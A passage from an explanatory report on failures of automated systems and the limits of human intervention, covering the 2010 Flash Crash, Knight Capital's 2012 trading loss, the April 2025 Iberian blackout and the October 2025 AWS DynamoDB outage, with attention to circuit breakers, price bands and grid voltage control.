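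Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at 39.98 dollars at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and 39.51 dollars by 2:50. Many of the sellers were small investors with stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

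### How volume fed back into the selling program

Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means that many buyers are present, but on 6 May it largely meant that the same contracts were changing hands several times. In the journal version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 29% of all trading on the day of the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Other market makers held at most 1,500. Both groups had to resell quickly anything they bought beyond these amounts, and every resale added to the volume without adding a buyer who meant to keep the contract.

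The program sold contracts to fast traders, who resold them and so raised the trading volume for that minute. Because the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, it sold more in the next minute, creating a feedback loop.

A small calculation gives an idea of the strength of this effect. Suppose that other people trade *U* contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in all before someone keeps it. If the program sells *s* contracts a minute, total volume is *U* + *m* · *s*. The program settles at 9% of that total, which gives

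*s* = 0.09 · *U* / (1 − 0.09 · *m*)

If every buyer keeps the contract, *m* is 1 and the program sells about a tenth of *U*. If each contract changes hands five times, it sells about a sixth of *U*, and if each changes hands ten times, it sells nine tenths. Above eleven times there is no stable pace, and sales grow from minute to minute. Nobody knows the value of *m* that afternoon, and *U* was not constant, because nervous investors were trading more anyway. But the formula shows that resales alone can speed up such a program many times over, even if the number of lasting buyers stays the same.

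In the three days before the crash, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands per minute during the trading day. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours for the whole order. On the day of the crash, it sold 35,000 contracts in a little over 13 minutes, almost five times as fast.

Falling prices produced further selling. A market maker who already holds as much as he can afford to risk will buy more only at a much lower price, and may start to sell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further. Stop-loss orders work similarly, since each sale they trigger may push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

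### Why a pause could do what no trader could

A single trader who thought the E-mini was absurdly cheap could not have stopped the fall by buying. During the decline, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, a gap worth almost $1.9 billion. The trader would have had to fill much of this gap and would have lost heavily if nobody else followed. It was safer for each buyer to wait until others had bought, and the price kept falling while they all waited. Market makers who withdrew to protect themselves reduced the number of buyers further.

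The fund company was in a better position, because it could have switched off its program. But its staff would have had about three and a half minutes to recognise that the program was responding to volume it had helped to create. Switching it off would also not have cancelled other people's stop-loss orders or brought back the buyers who had left.

The pause applied to everyone at once, because the E-mini trades on only one exchange. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade took place. The reselling stopped, and no falling price could trigger another stop-loss order. The exchange then reopened as it does every morning, with an auction that set a single starting price for all the collected orders, so no buyer had to go first. When trading resumed, the price rose even though the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell.

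The five-second pause that afternoon was automatic, though people had chosen its trigger beforehand. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening. The safeguard stops trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Bainbridge considered this kind of automatic response necessary for processes that fail within seconds. The pause also carried little risk, because a futures market can stop safely, at least for a few seconds.

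The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is good but not conclusive, because Aldrich and colleagues found another change at almost the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. When the lag reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have left the market because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues leave this open and think the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

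The pause also did not directly affect shares, which trade on many exchanges. More than three minutes after trading in the E-mini resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed a nervous market and one very large, unusually aggressive sale. A CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), summed up their report in *Crash Cart* with the words "there was no one culprit". Critics doubted that the sale could have had such an effect, and the Chicago exchange contested the finding, according to Fortune (2016). Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program had never sold aggressively and had only offered contracts and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the fund's trading data, found that about half its orders waited for buyers and half sold at whatever price was available.

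In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They found that on the three days before the crash, these traders accounted for about 34% of all aggressive sales (sales that accept a buyer's standing offer at once), but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. They took the last remaining offers at the old price and left slower traders to deal at the new one. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but when nearly everyone is selling, it pushes the price down further.

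The journal version makes a narrower claim. It compares, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with prices, and finds that this pattern did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders while prices fell, but did for the other market makers. This is evidence against the idea that the high-frequency traders' programs malfunctioned or that the traders panicked. They may still have made the fall worse, because trading that does little damage in a market full of buyers can do a lot when the buyers have gone. The finding also gives the regulators less independent support than it seems to, because they had used the same economists' early results.

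Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, offers what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and the share market broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in others, by buying from the seller and reselling elsewhere (Menkveld 2017). When they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in his own market. If arbitrage did break down, the link between the markets had two opposite effects that afternoon. It carried the fall into shares, but it had also been spreading the sale over more buyers, and the E-mini fell fastest when that link failed.

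In April 2015 the US authorities brought charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his parents' London house. In a practice called spoofing, he placed large orders that he intended to cancel, to make others believe that many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, and moved them whenever the price moved so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May 2010 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. His orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. He admitted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

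Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steep decline began and five minutes before the lowest price. Aldrich and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that the orders caused the crash. They tested whether sell orders placed well away from the current price, as Sarao's were, affect later prices, and found little or no effect. They could not rule out that some trading programs looked for such orders and drove other traders out of the market. Even if this happened, they argued, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

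The courts did not have to decide how much of the crash Sarao caused, because spoofing was an offence whether or not it caused a crash. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than 38 million dollars. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had already spent four months in a London jail and had helped prosecutors with other cases. He was accountable for deceiving the market over several years, but his conviction is little evidence of how much he contributed to the crash.

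The regulators' account remains the most plausible because it fits both the trades and the full record of orders that Aldrich and colleagues examined. It still allows for substantial contributions from other causes. Perrow's idea of a normal accident fits the crash much better than Überlingen, since most of those involved followed ordinary strategies that did harm only in combination.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

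Two years later a single company lost control of its own program, and the obstacle was different. Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the events of the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was complete.

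In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker that had switched Power Peg on when included in an order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check. From then on, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

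From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Trading opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake before it could do any damage. But Knight had not set up these emails as alarms, and the staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server began to process orders with the flag and kept sending small orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced millions of orders and more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. The fault also affected other traders, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more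 than half the volume.

Senior staff completed the first of the five steps of an intervention, noticing the problem, but not the step of understanding it. At the opening they saw a large position building up in an account that collected trades the system could not match to any customer order. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring program also fell behind when volume was high and then gave wrong figures. It displayed no limits, so staff had to remember that this account had a limit of two million dollars.

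The technicians then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common and usually sensible response when trouble starts on the day of a software change, but here the new code was the only thing that kept the flag from starting Power Peg. Without it, customer orders arriving at those seven servers also started the old function, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

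The technicians based their repair on a wrong guess about the cause, and they had no safe way to test that guess on the live system. Comparing the eighth server with the others would have revealed the difference, but it would have taken time, and Knight was losing money every minute. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market without a diagnosis, and unlike the traders of May 2010, it did not need anyone else's cooperation. But it had no procedure that told the technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

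The SEC listed simple measures that could have prevented the loss, such as having a second person check the installation, or a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost almost 7.5 million dollars. It corrected that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars for weak controls, in the first case under the SEC's market access rule, and the SEC's order does not name the technician who missed the server (SEC, 2013).

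### Controls and their side effects

Exchanges and regulators now use several kinds of control, which act at different points between a single order and the whole market.

| Control | Acts on | What sets it off | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short pause in futures trading | One contract | Stop-loss orders would push the price beyond a set range | No trades for 5 to 20 seconds, then an auction |
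| Price bands | One share or fund | The best price offered or bid reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds | No trades outside the band; then a five-minute pause |
| Market-wide halt | All shares | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt, or at 20% no more trading that day |
| Pre-trade limits | Orders leaving one broker | An order exceeds limits on price, size or capital, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's system rejects the order |
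| Kill switch | All orders of one firm or program | A person's decision, or losses above a limit | The firm stops trading |

Some of these ideas are older than high-frequency trading. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) traces certain limits on futures prices to the crash of October 1987. The limits for share index futures now widen from 7% to 13% and then 20%.

Price bands address what happened to Accenture. For large companies' shares above three dollars, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. At an average of 39.98 dollars, nobody could have sold below about 37.98. The bands would be less reliable against an error like Knight's, because a program that moves a price gradually also moves the band.

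Pre-trade limits are better suited to that problem, since they stop the order before it reaches anyone else. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already applied to Knight in 2012. It requires brokers to have automatic limits on their orders and their chief executives to certify every year that these controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that mentioned only "processes" for complying. The company had controls at earlier points in its system, but no adequate ones at the last point before the market, where 212 orders had turned into millions.

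A kill switch would have helped Knight, which had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group but none for SMARS. However, a kill switch can only prevent further orders. The firm still has to sell the shares it bought by mistake at a loss, so the switch helps most when used early. But if a large market maker shuts down while prices are falling, its customers have to find another way to trade, and the market loses a buyer when it already has too few. That is a reason to have a switch that can stop one program without stopping the whole firm.

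Halts have side effects, especially when trading resumes. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, share prices fell far enough to cause four market-wide halts, which the exchanges later examined in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). After one halt, hundreds of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange were slow to reopen, according to Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure*. Until they reopened, anyone pricing a fund that held them lacked their current prices. A halt in one place can thus cut the links between markets that Menkveld and Yueshen consider important for absorbing a large sale. Another worry is that traders who see a halt coming will rush to sell and so trigger it.

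In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues favoured short pauses with an orderly reopening over taxes or fees on fast trading. They wanted exchanges to pause trading when buy and sell orders were far out of balance, without waiting for the price to collapse. This would leave less time for feedback to build up, but it would also interrupt some large sales that the market could have absorbed.

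Pauses in single shares have become routine. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 five-minute pauses in American shares and funds in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but in almost nine cases out of ten the 15-second wait ended without a pause. About 65% of the pauses were in shares outside the main indices priced at three dollars or more, so the pauses mostly affect smaller companies.

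Trading can also stall without triggering an automatic pause. This happens when the best offer to buy is below the price band while the best offer to sell is still inside it, leaving buyers and sellers too far apart to trade. It happened more than a million times in 2025, and some securities spent a significant part of the day in this condition.

The committee saw no need to change the bands, but its members, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, run the system themselves. Its figures give the number of pauses, not what prices would have done without them. The figures are broken down by type of security, price, time of day and volatility, but not by whether a person or a program placed the orders, so they cannot show whether AI in trading contributed to the increase. The bands apply to both kinds of order, but only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. As of May 2026, the committee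 was preparing to extend them to overnight trading.

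## The blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the European investigation, reports that Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16. An electricity grid cannot be stopped safely in the way a stock exchange can halt trading for five minutes and then reopen, because hospitals, trains and telephones need power at every moment and a restart takes hours.

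ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Some worked for the Spanish grid company or the Spanish regulator, but the panel's two leaders came from Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, and none of those it lists involves AI. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board, Damian Cortinas, saw no sign of a cyber-attack. The blackout was the first in the European system triggered by excessive voltage.

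### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main long-distance lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but the actual voltage varies from place to place and minute to minute. Equipment stops working properly if the voltage drops too low, and too high a voltage can destroy insulation. The common European range for these lines is 380 to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV.

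Grids use alternating current, which reverses direction 100 times a second. Some of the power therefore flows back and forth without doing any work, repeatedly building up the electric and magnetic fields around cables and coils. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). They measure active power, which lights lamps and turns motors, in megawatts (MW). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

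A line does both. On balance it supplies roughly

*Q* = *B* · *V*² − *X* · *I*²

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. If the line carries a lot of current, the second term is large and the line absorbs reactive power. If it carries little, the first term dominates and the line pushes the voltage up. An emptier grid therefore has a higher voltage, unless something absorbs the surplus.

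Spain absorbed part of the reactive power with shunt reactors, large coils that operators connected or disconnected by hand. Gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants were supposed to make the finer adjustments. Operating Procedure 7.4 required them to absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose and less when it fell. Under another rule, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the active power they produced, so a solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

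Generators across continental Europe run in step at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz), and the lines between them act rather like springs. After a disturbance, the generators in one region may swing against those in another, sending power back and forth between them. These oscillations normally die out, and better damping in the grid makes them die out faster. If the damping is poor, they can grow until lines between the regions disconnect.

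Protection devices are the last element. A relay measures the voltage at a transformer or plant and disconnects it within a fraction of a second when the voltage passes a set value. This protects that equipment, regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid.

### Half an hour of oscillations

Voltages in Spain had been fluctuating noticeably since about 10:30. Just after noon, operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, had to deal with two large oscillations. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) lists their actions minute by minute.

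| Time | In the grid | What the operators did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03 | An oscillation begins, with one swing about every 1.6 seconds; voltage at two substations swings by more than 30 kV | |
| 12:04–12:08 | The oscillation dies out shortly after 12:07 | Disconnected four shunt reactors, agreed with the French grid company to cut exports by 800 MW, and connected five lines |
| 12:11 | | Fixed the flow on a direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW |
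| 12:16–12:17 | The same oscillation returns, weaker | Disconnected a reactor |
| 12:19–12:21 | A slower oscillation begins, with one swing every five seconds | Arranged further cuts in exports to France and Portugal, connected a line and disconnected a reactor |
| 12:22 | The slow oscillation ends and voltage begins to rise | |
| 12:24–12:25 | | Disconnected two reactors and connected a line |
| 12:26–12:28 | | Connected five reactors and ordered a gas-fired plant to start |
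| 12:30 | Voltage is between 410 and 420 kV | |

Most of these steps came from a protocol that the Spanish and French companies had agreed on for handling oscillations, and almost all of them raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that connecting more lines ties the grid together more firmly, which improves damping. But the same power then spreads over more lines, so each carries less current and absorbs less reactive power, which raises the voltage. The operators had connected ten lines by 12:25, three of them an hour earlier.

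Cutting exports worked in the same direction, because less power travelled along the lines to France. It also meant that some plants had to produce less, and Spain's balancing market chose them by price, regardless of location. The cheapest offers came mainly from solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so many lines lost load at once. The plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

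The operators disconnected the reactors for a different reason, to raise the voltage, which was too low during the oscillations and at one point fell slightly below 375 kV. When the oscillations stopped, the voltage recovered by itself while the reactors were still disconnected. These changes were hard to follow by hand. At 12:24, two minutes after the voltage had begun to rise, the operators disconnected two more reactors, and they reconnected one of these at 12:28. Voltage may still have been low at those two substations, but the sequence looks like a correction that came too late. The committee's list shows only three of the eight reactors they had disconnected since noon going back into service.

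ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the panel's findings, describes the higher voltage as a natural result of the measures and says it stayed within the permitted range. It lists the emptier lines among the causes of the blackout but gives no figure for their share. The measures did not bring the voltage to a dangerous level by themselves, since it was still below 420 kV at 12:32, but they left the grid with less room for a further rise and less equipment absorbing reactive power.

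Whether the measures were justified despite this drawback depends on how well they worked. According to the panel, they successfully damped the oscillations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute for the power industry, is more sceptical. It estimates that damping during the oscillations was close to zero, and it takes their return as evidence that the operators had not dealt with the cause. It suggests that starting hydroelectric plants or other large rotating machines with suitable controls would probably have helped more. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in the dispute, paid for the review.

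Red Eléctrica's own account lends some support to EPRI's view of the 12:03 oscillation. Red Eléctrica attributes the oscillation to a probable control fault in one solar plant in the province of Badajoz, and says that it stopped once the plant had stabilised. If so, stiffening the grid addressed the effect without correcting its source. The measures are more likely to have worked against the slower oscillation, a natural one in which the grids of Spain and Portugal swing against that of central Europe.

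In either case the operators could hardly have ignored oscillations of this size. They had to control both damping and voltage, but the measures that improved damping also changed the voltage, so they needed a separate and equally fast way to lower it. They had only the reactors, which took minutes, and the gas plant, which needed an hour and a half to start. To have the plant running by 12:32, they would have had to order it at about 11:00, an hour before the first large oscillation.

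### From minutes to tenths of a second

The two Spanish accounts disagree about the voltage at 12:30. Red Eléctrica says it was still rising, while the government committee says it had peaked a few minutes earlier and was falling. The panel's finding that the reactors helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32 fits the committee's account better. If that account is right, the operators had some reason to believe that the five reactors had been enough.

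At 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb almost everywhere in Spain. At the Olmedilla substation it rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW in that minute, largely to follow new production schedules, and they also absorbed less reactive power. These reductions may partly have resulted from the operators' own request to cut exports to Portugal, which was just taking effect. Output from smaller plants fell by about another 525 MW. Protection devices then disconnected generators, and the grid collapsed.

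| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations in Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Many plants at once |
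| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped, and the grid collapsed | All that remained |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. Without them, the voltage at their connection to the main grid jumped from just under 418 to 424 kV. The lines to the north also carried less power, which pushed the voltage up further. Each disconnection thus made the next more likely, and this feedback turned a local fault into a cascade. Spain went from exporting about 1,500 MW to France at 12:32:00 to importing 3,800 MW eighty seconds later.

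Operators could still have helped a little in the minute before the Granada transformer tripped, since only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use. But after the voltage started to rise at 12:22, they took four minutes to connect the first reactor and two more minutes to connect the other four. At that pace they might have added one or two in the 57 seconds available, provided they recognised at once what was happening. The losses in Granada and Badajoz were then 19 seconds apart, which left time to notice an alarm and perhaps read it, but little more.

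After that, people could no longer act in time. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. Red Eléctrica counted 834 MW of generation disconnecting within 0.65 seconds. From 12:33:18 the committee's chronology lists nearly twenty separate losses in under two seconds, about one every tenth of a second, which was too fast for any operator to read the names of the plants, let alone choose between them.

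The automatic defences were fast enough, but they were designed to correct low frequency rather than high voltage. When a grid loses generation, its frequency drops, and relays disconnect consumers in steps to restore the balance. In Spain they began at 49.5 Hz with pumps that fill reservoirs, and reached the last step, at 48 Hz, less than two seconds later. The relays worked as designed, but with fewer consumers connected, the lines carried less power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. The direct-current link, which the operators had fixed at 1,000 MW to damp the oscillations, kept exporting that amount to France almost to the end.

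The expert panel's simulations found that even with much more inertia, Spain would still have fallen out of step. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating machines to keep turning, which slows any change in frequency, and solar panels have none. Many commentators blamed a lack of inertia in the weeks after the blackout, and the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* cites the panel's result against them. In the simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

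Restarting the grid was again work for people. Engineers in Spain used power from France and Morocco. They also tried to start separate regions from their own plants, but this failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other places. Grid companies could not always reach the plants by phone, because voice systems at some plants and local networks had failed. The Spanish high-voltage grid was fully restored at about four the next morning.

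### What the control room could not see or command

Red Eléctrica could not see a large part of the lost generation, because it receives no measurements from plants below 1 MW, which include rooftop solar panels. When these panels switch off, the houses below them draw power from the grid, which looks like a rise in demand in the control room. After the second oscillation, apparent demand rose by about 845 MW, and Red Eléctrica later attributed nearly 700 MW of this to small plants. Another 317 MW followed in the minute after 12:32. Data from two makers of solar equipment confirm that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could have ordered them to stay on.

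Many large wind and solar plants share a private network, which gathers their power and feeds it into the main grid through a transformer. The transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage on the plants' side was too high. On the main grid's side it was about 418 kV, well within limits, so an operator who looked only at the main grid would have had no warning. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier and could not adjust quickly enough as the voltage rose. The inference is plausible, and EPRI also observed that fast changes on the main grid caused excessive voltage in the private networks.

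The control room also could not know at what voltage each plant would disconnect. Plants had to tolerate 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The panel found that many protection devices were set below the required voltage, or set to act instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings would have left almost no margin, because the grid was allowed to reach 435 kV.

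The conventional plants were visible, but the panel found that those in the centre and south-west of Spain absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, adds that one plant in Andalusia had dropped out of the plan the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it for part of the night, then decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. According to EPRI, the number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest so far that year.

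The operators' actions made the state of the grid harder to assess. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Control rooms generally have software that calculates what would happen if a line or a plant failed, but it often runs only every five or ten minutes. An operator who switches several lines and reactors between two runs is relying on results that no longer match the grid. EPRI noted that the reports it had reviewed did not document which of these tools Red Eléctrica had or how they performed.

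The official limits did not serve as a warning either. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain exceeded the nominal value by more than 10% for 16 seconds. The European incident classification counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that standard none occurred in Spain, although this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

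### Who failed whom

Red Eléctrica holds the generating companies responsible. It says that conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they were obliged to, that wind and solar plants missed their own requirement in about 22% of cases, and that several plants disconnected while the voltage at their connection was still within limits. Companies design and run grids to survive the loss of any one component, but Red Eléctrica counts a dozen failures in a row. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its planning had always assumed that all plants met the technical rules, and that reactors could not make up for plants that did not.

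The generating companies reply that the grid was badly prepared. In a review for Iberdrola and Endesa, EPRI describes a persistent problem with high voltage in Spain, which had disconnected plants and consumers before, and asks whether enough voltage-controlling plants were running that day. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute working with data from the companies' association, called its conclusions preliminary because it was still analysing some questions, and said a more thorough analysis would need information that only Red Eléctrica held. According to Strategic Energy, renewable energy associations add that the law did not allow their members' plants to take part in voltage control. This is a good answer to the complaint that these plants did not react to the voltage, but it does not address the complaint that protection devices acted too early.

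In June 2025, the government's committee, under the energy minister Sara Aagesen, criticised the grid company, Red Eléctrica, for planning failures and insufficient capacity for voltage control, and the plants for disconnecting prematurely. The press and Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, read the committee's report mainly as criticism of the grid company.

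ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability, but its findings bear on both arguments. They support Red Eléctrica on the early disconnections and on the conventional plants, several of which reached the required value less than 75% of the time. They also show that the requirement was weak, because it did not specify how quickly a plant had to react, and a plant that did not comply lost no money. The weakest part of Red Eléctrica's defence is therefore its assumption that every plant would comply, which left its plan with no reserve if some did not. The rule-makers also bear some responsibility, since Red Eléctrica had proposed stricter rules and one of its proposals had awaited approval since 2021.

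By April 2026, the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, had opened about fifty sanction proceedings against Red Eléctrica, theiel companies Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy, and two associations that run nuclear power stations, according to Diari Catalunya's *One Year Since the Great Blackout*. The proceedings may take up to 18 months. At a parliamentary inquiry on 20 April 2026, a member asked the head of Iberdrola's Spanish business whether all recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and the companies should be made public, since some people had called the published ones partial and out of context (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

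### More automation, and more time

Spain changed Operating Procedure 7.4 on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, to let wind and solar plants help control voltage. A plant that does this absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises, even if its output is falling. This weakens the feedback that drove the cascade. Red Eléctrica has also adopted "reinforced operation", keeping more gas-fired plants connected for voltage control. In effect, it orders the missing plant every morning as a precaution. This costs money, but operators no longer have to foresee the need an hour and a half ahead.

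The panel wants automatic control for the shunt reactors because switching by hand was too slow. This is hard to dispute for a process that becomes uncontrollable within a minute, and Bainbridge recommended automatic control for such cases. But the design will need care. During the slow oscillation, the voltage at one substation moved by up to 28 kV every five seconds, and a device that responded to each swing would have connected and disconnected its reactor repeatedly. It would have to wait or respond to an average voltage, which would make it slower.

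Other proposals would slow the disturbance to give operators more time to respond. Red Eléctrica would like plants to spread a change of schedule over ten minutes. Newer plants now take 100 to 120 seconds, so the resulting change in voltage would be five or six times slower. The panel recommends that Spain keep its grid below 420 kV, as its neighbours do. At the rate voltage was rising at 12:32, the 15 kV between that limit and 435 kV would have given the control room about one more minute. That is ample time for an automatic reactor, but an operator needs several minutes to notice a trend and reverse it, so the slower schedules would help operators far more.

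If these changes go ahead, the operators' task will shift from switching single reactors to keeping enough absorbing capacity in reserve. They would need to see that reserve, and the panel recommends showing it in real time. It also recommends better data on small solar plants and regular joint drills with the generating companies. All of its recommendations are voluntary. The drills may matter most, because operators who leave the reactors to a machine will have less practice with them when the machine fails. EPRI points out that Europe has no common requirement to train grid operators on simulators.

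## Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 and the move to AI operators

In a large cloud computing service, programs already do the kind of routine switching that Spain's grid operators did by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. It groups its data centres into 39 regions, and customers choose which ones run their software. Late on 19 October 2025 the region in northern Virginia failed, and AWS took more than 14 hours to restore normal service. The failure stopped Amazon's own video and music streaming and, for several hours, the messaging service Signal, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

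AWS engineers found the original fault within an hour and repaired it in less than three hours, then spent almost twelve more on problems that outlasted the repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes both the original fault and the later problems. AWS has committed to publishing such an account after every failure with broad and significant impact on customers. Because the company is describing its own failure, the account lacks the independence of the investigations into Überlingen or Knight Capital, but it is detailed and gives times to the minute. It attributes the failure to conventional automation and mentions no AI.

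### How a directory entry became empty

The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to reach each other on the internet. To use DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, a program looks up DynamoDB's name and receives a list of addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests among many servers. This list must change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine breaks down. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, far too many for people to keep up to date.

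AWS had divided this work between two kinds of program. The Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers for each entry and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor wrote the plan into the directory. Three Enactors ran independently in separate parts of the region, so that updates would continue if one failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in force.

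That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several entries. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly wrote the latest one into all the entries. It then began its usual clean-up, deleting plans much older than its own. At the same moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one, because it was relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was long out of date. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the entry.

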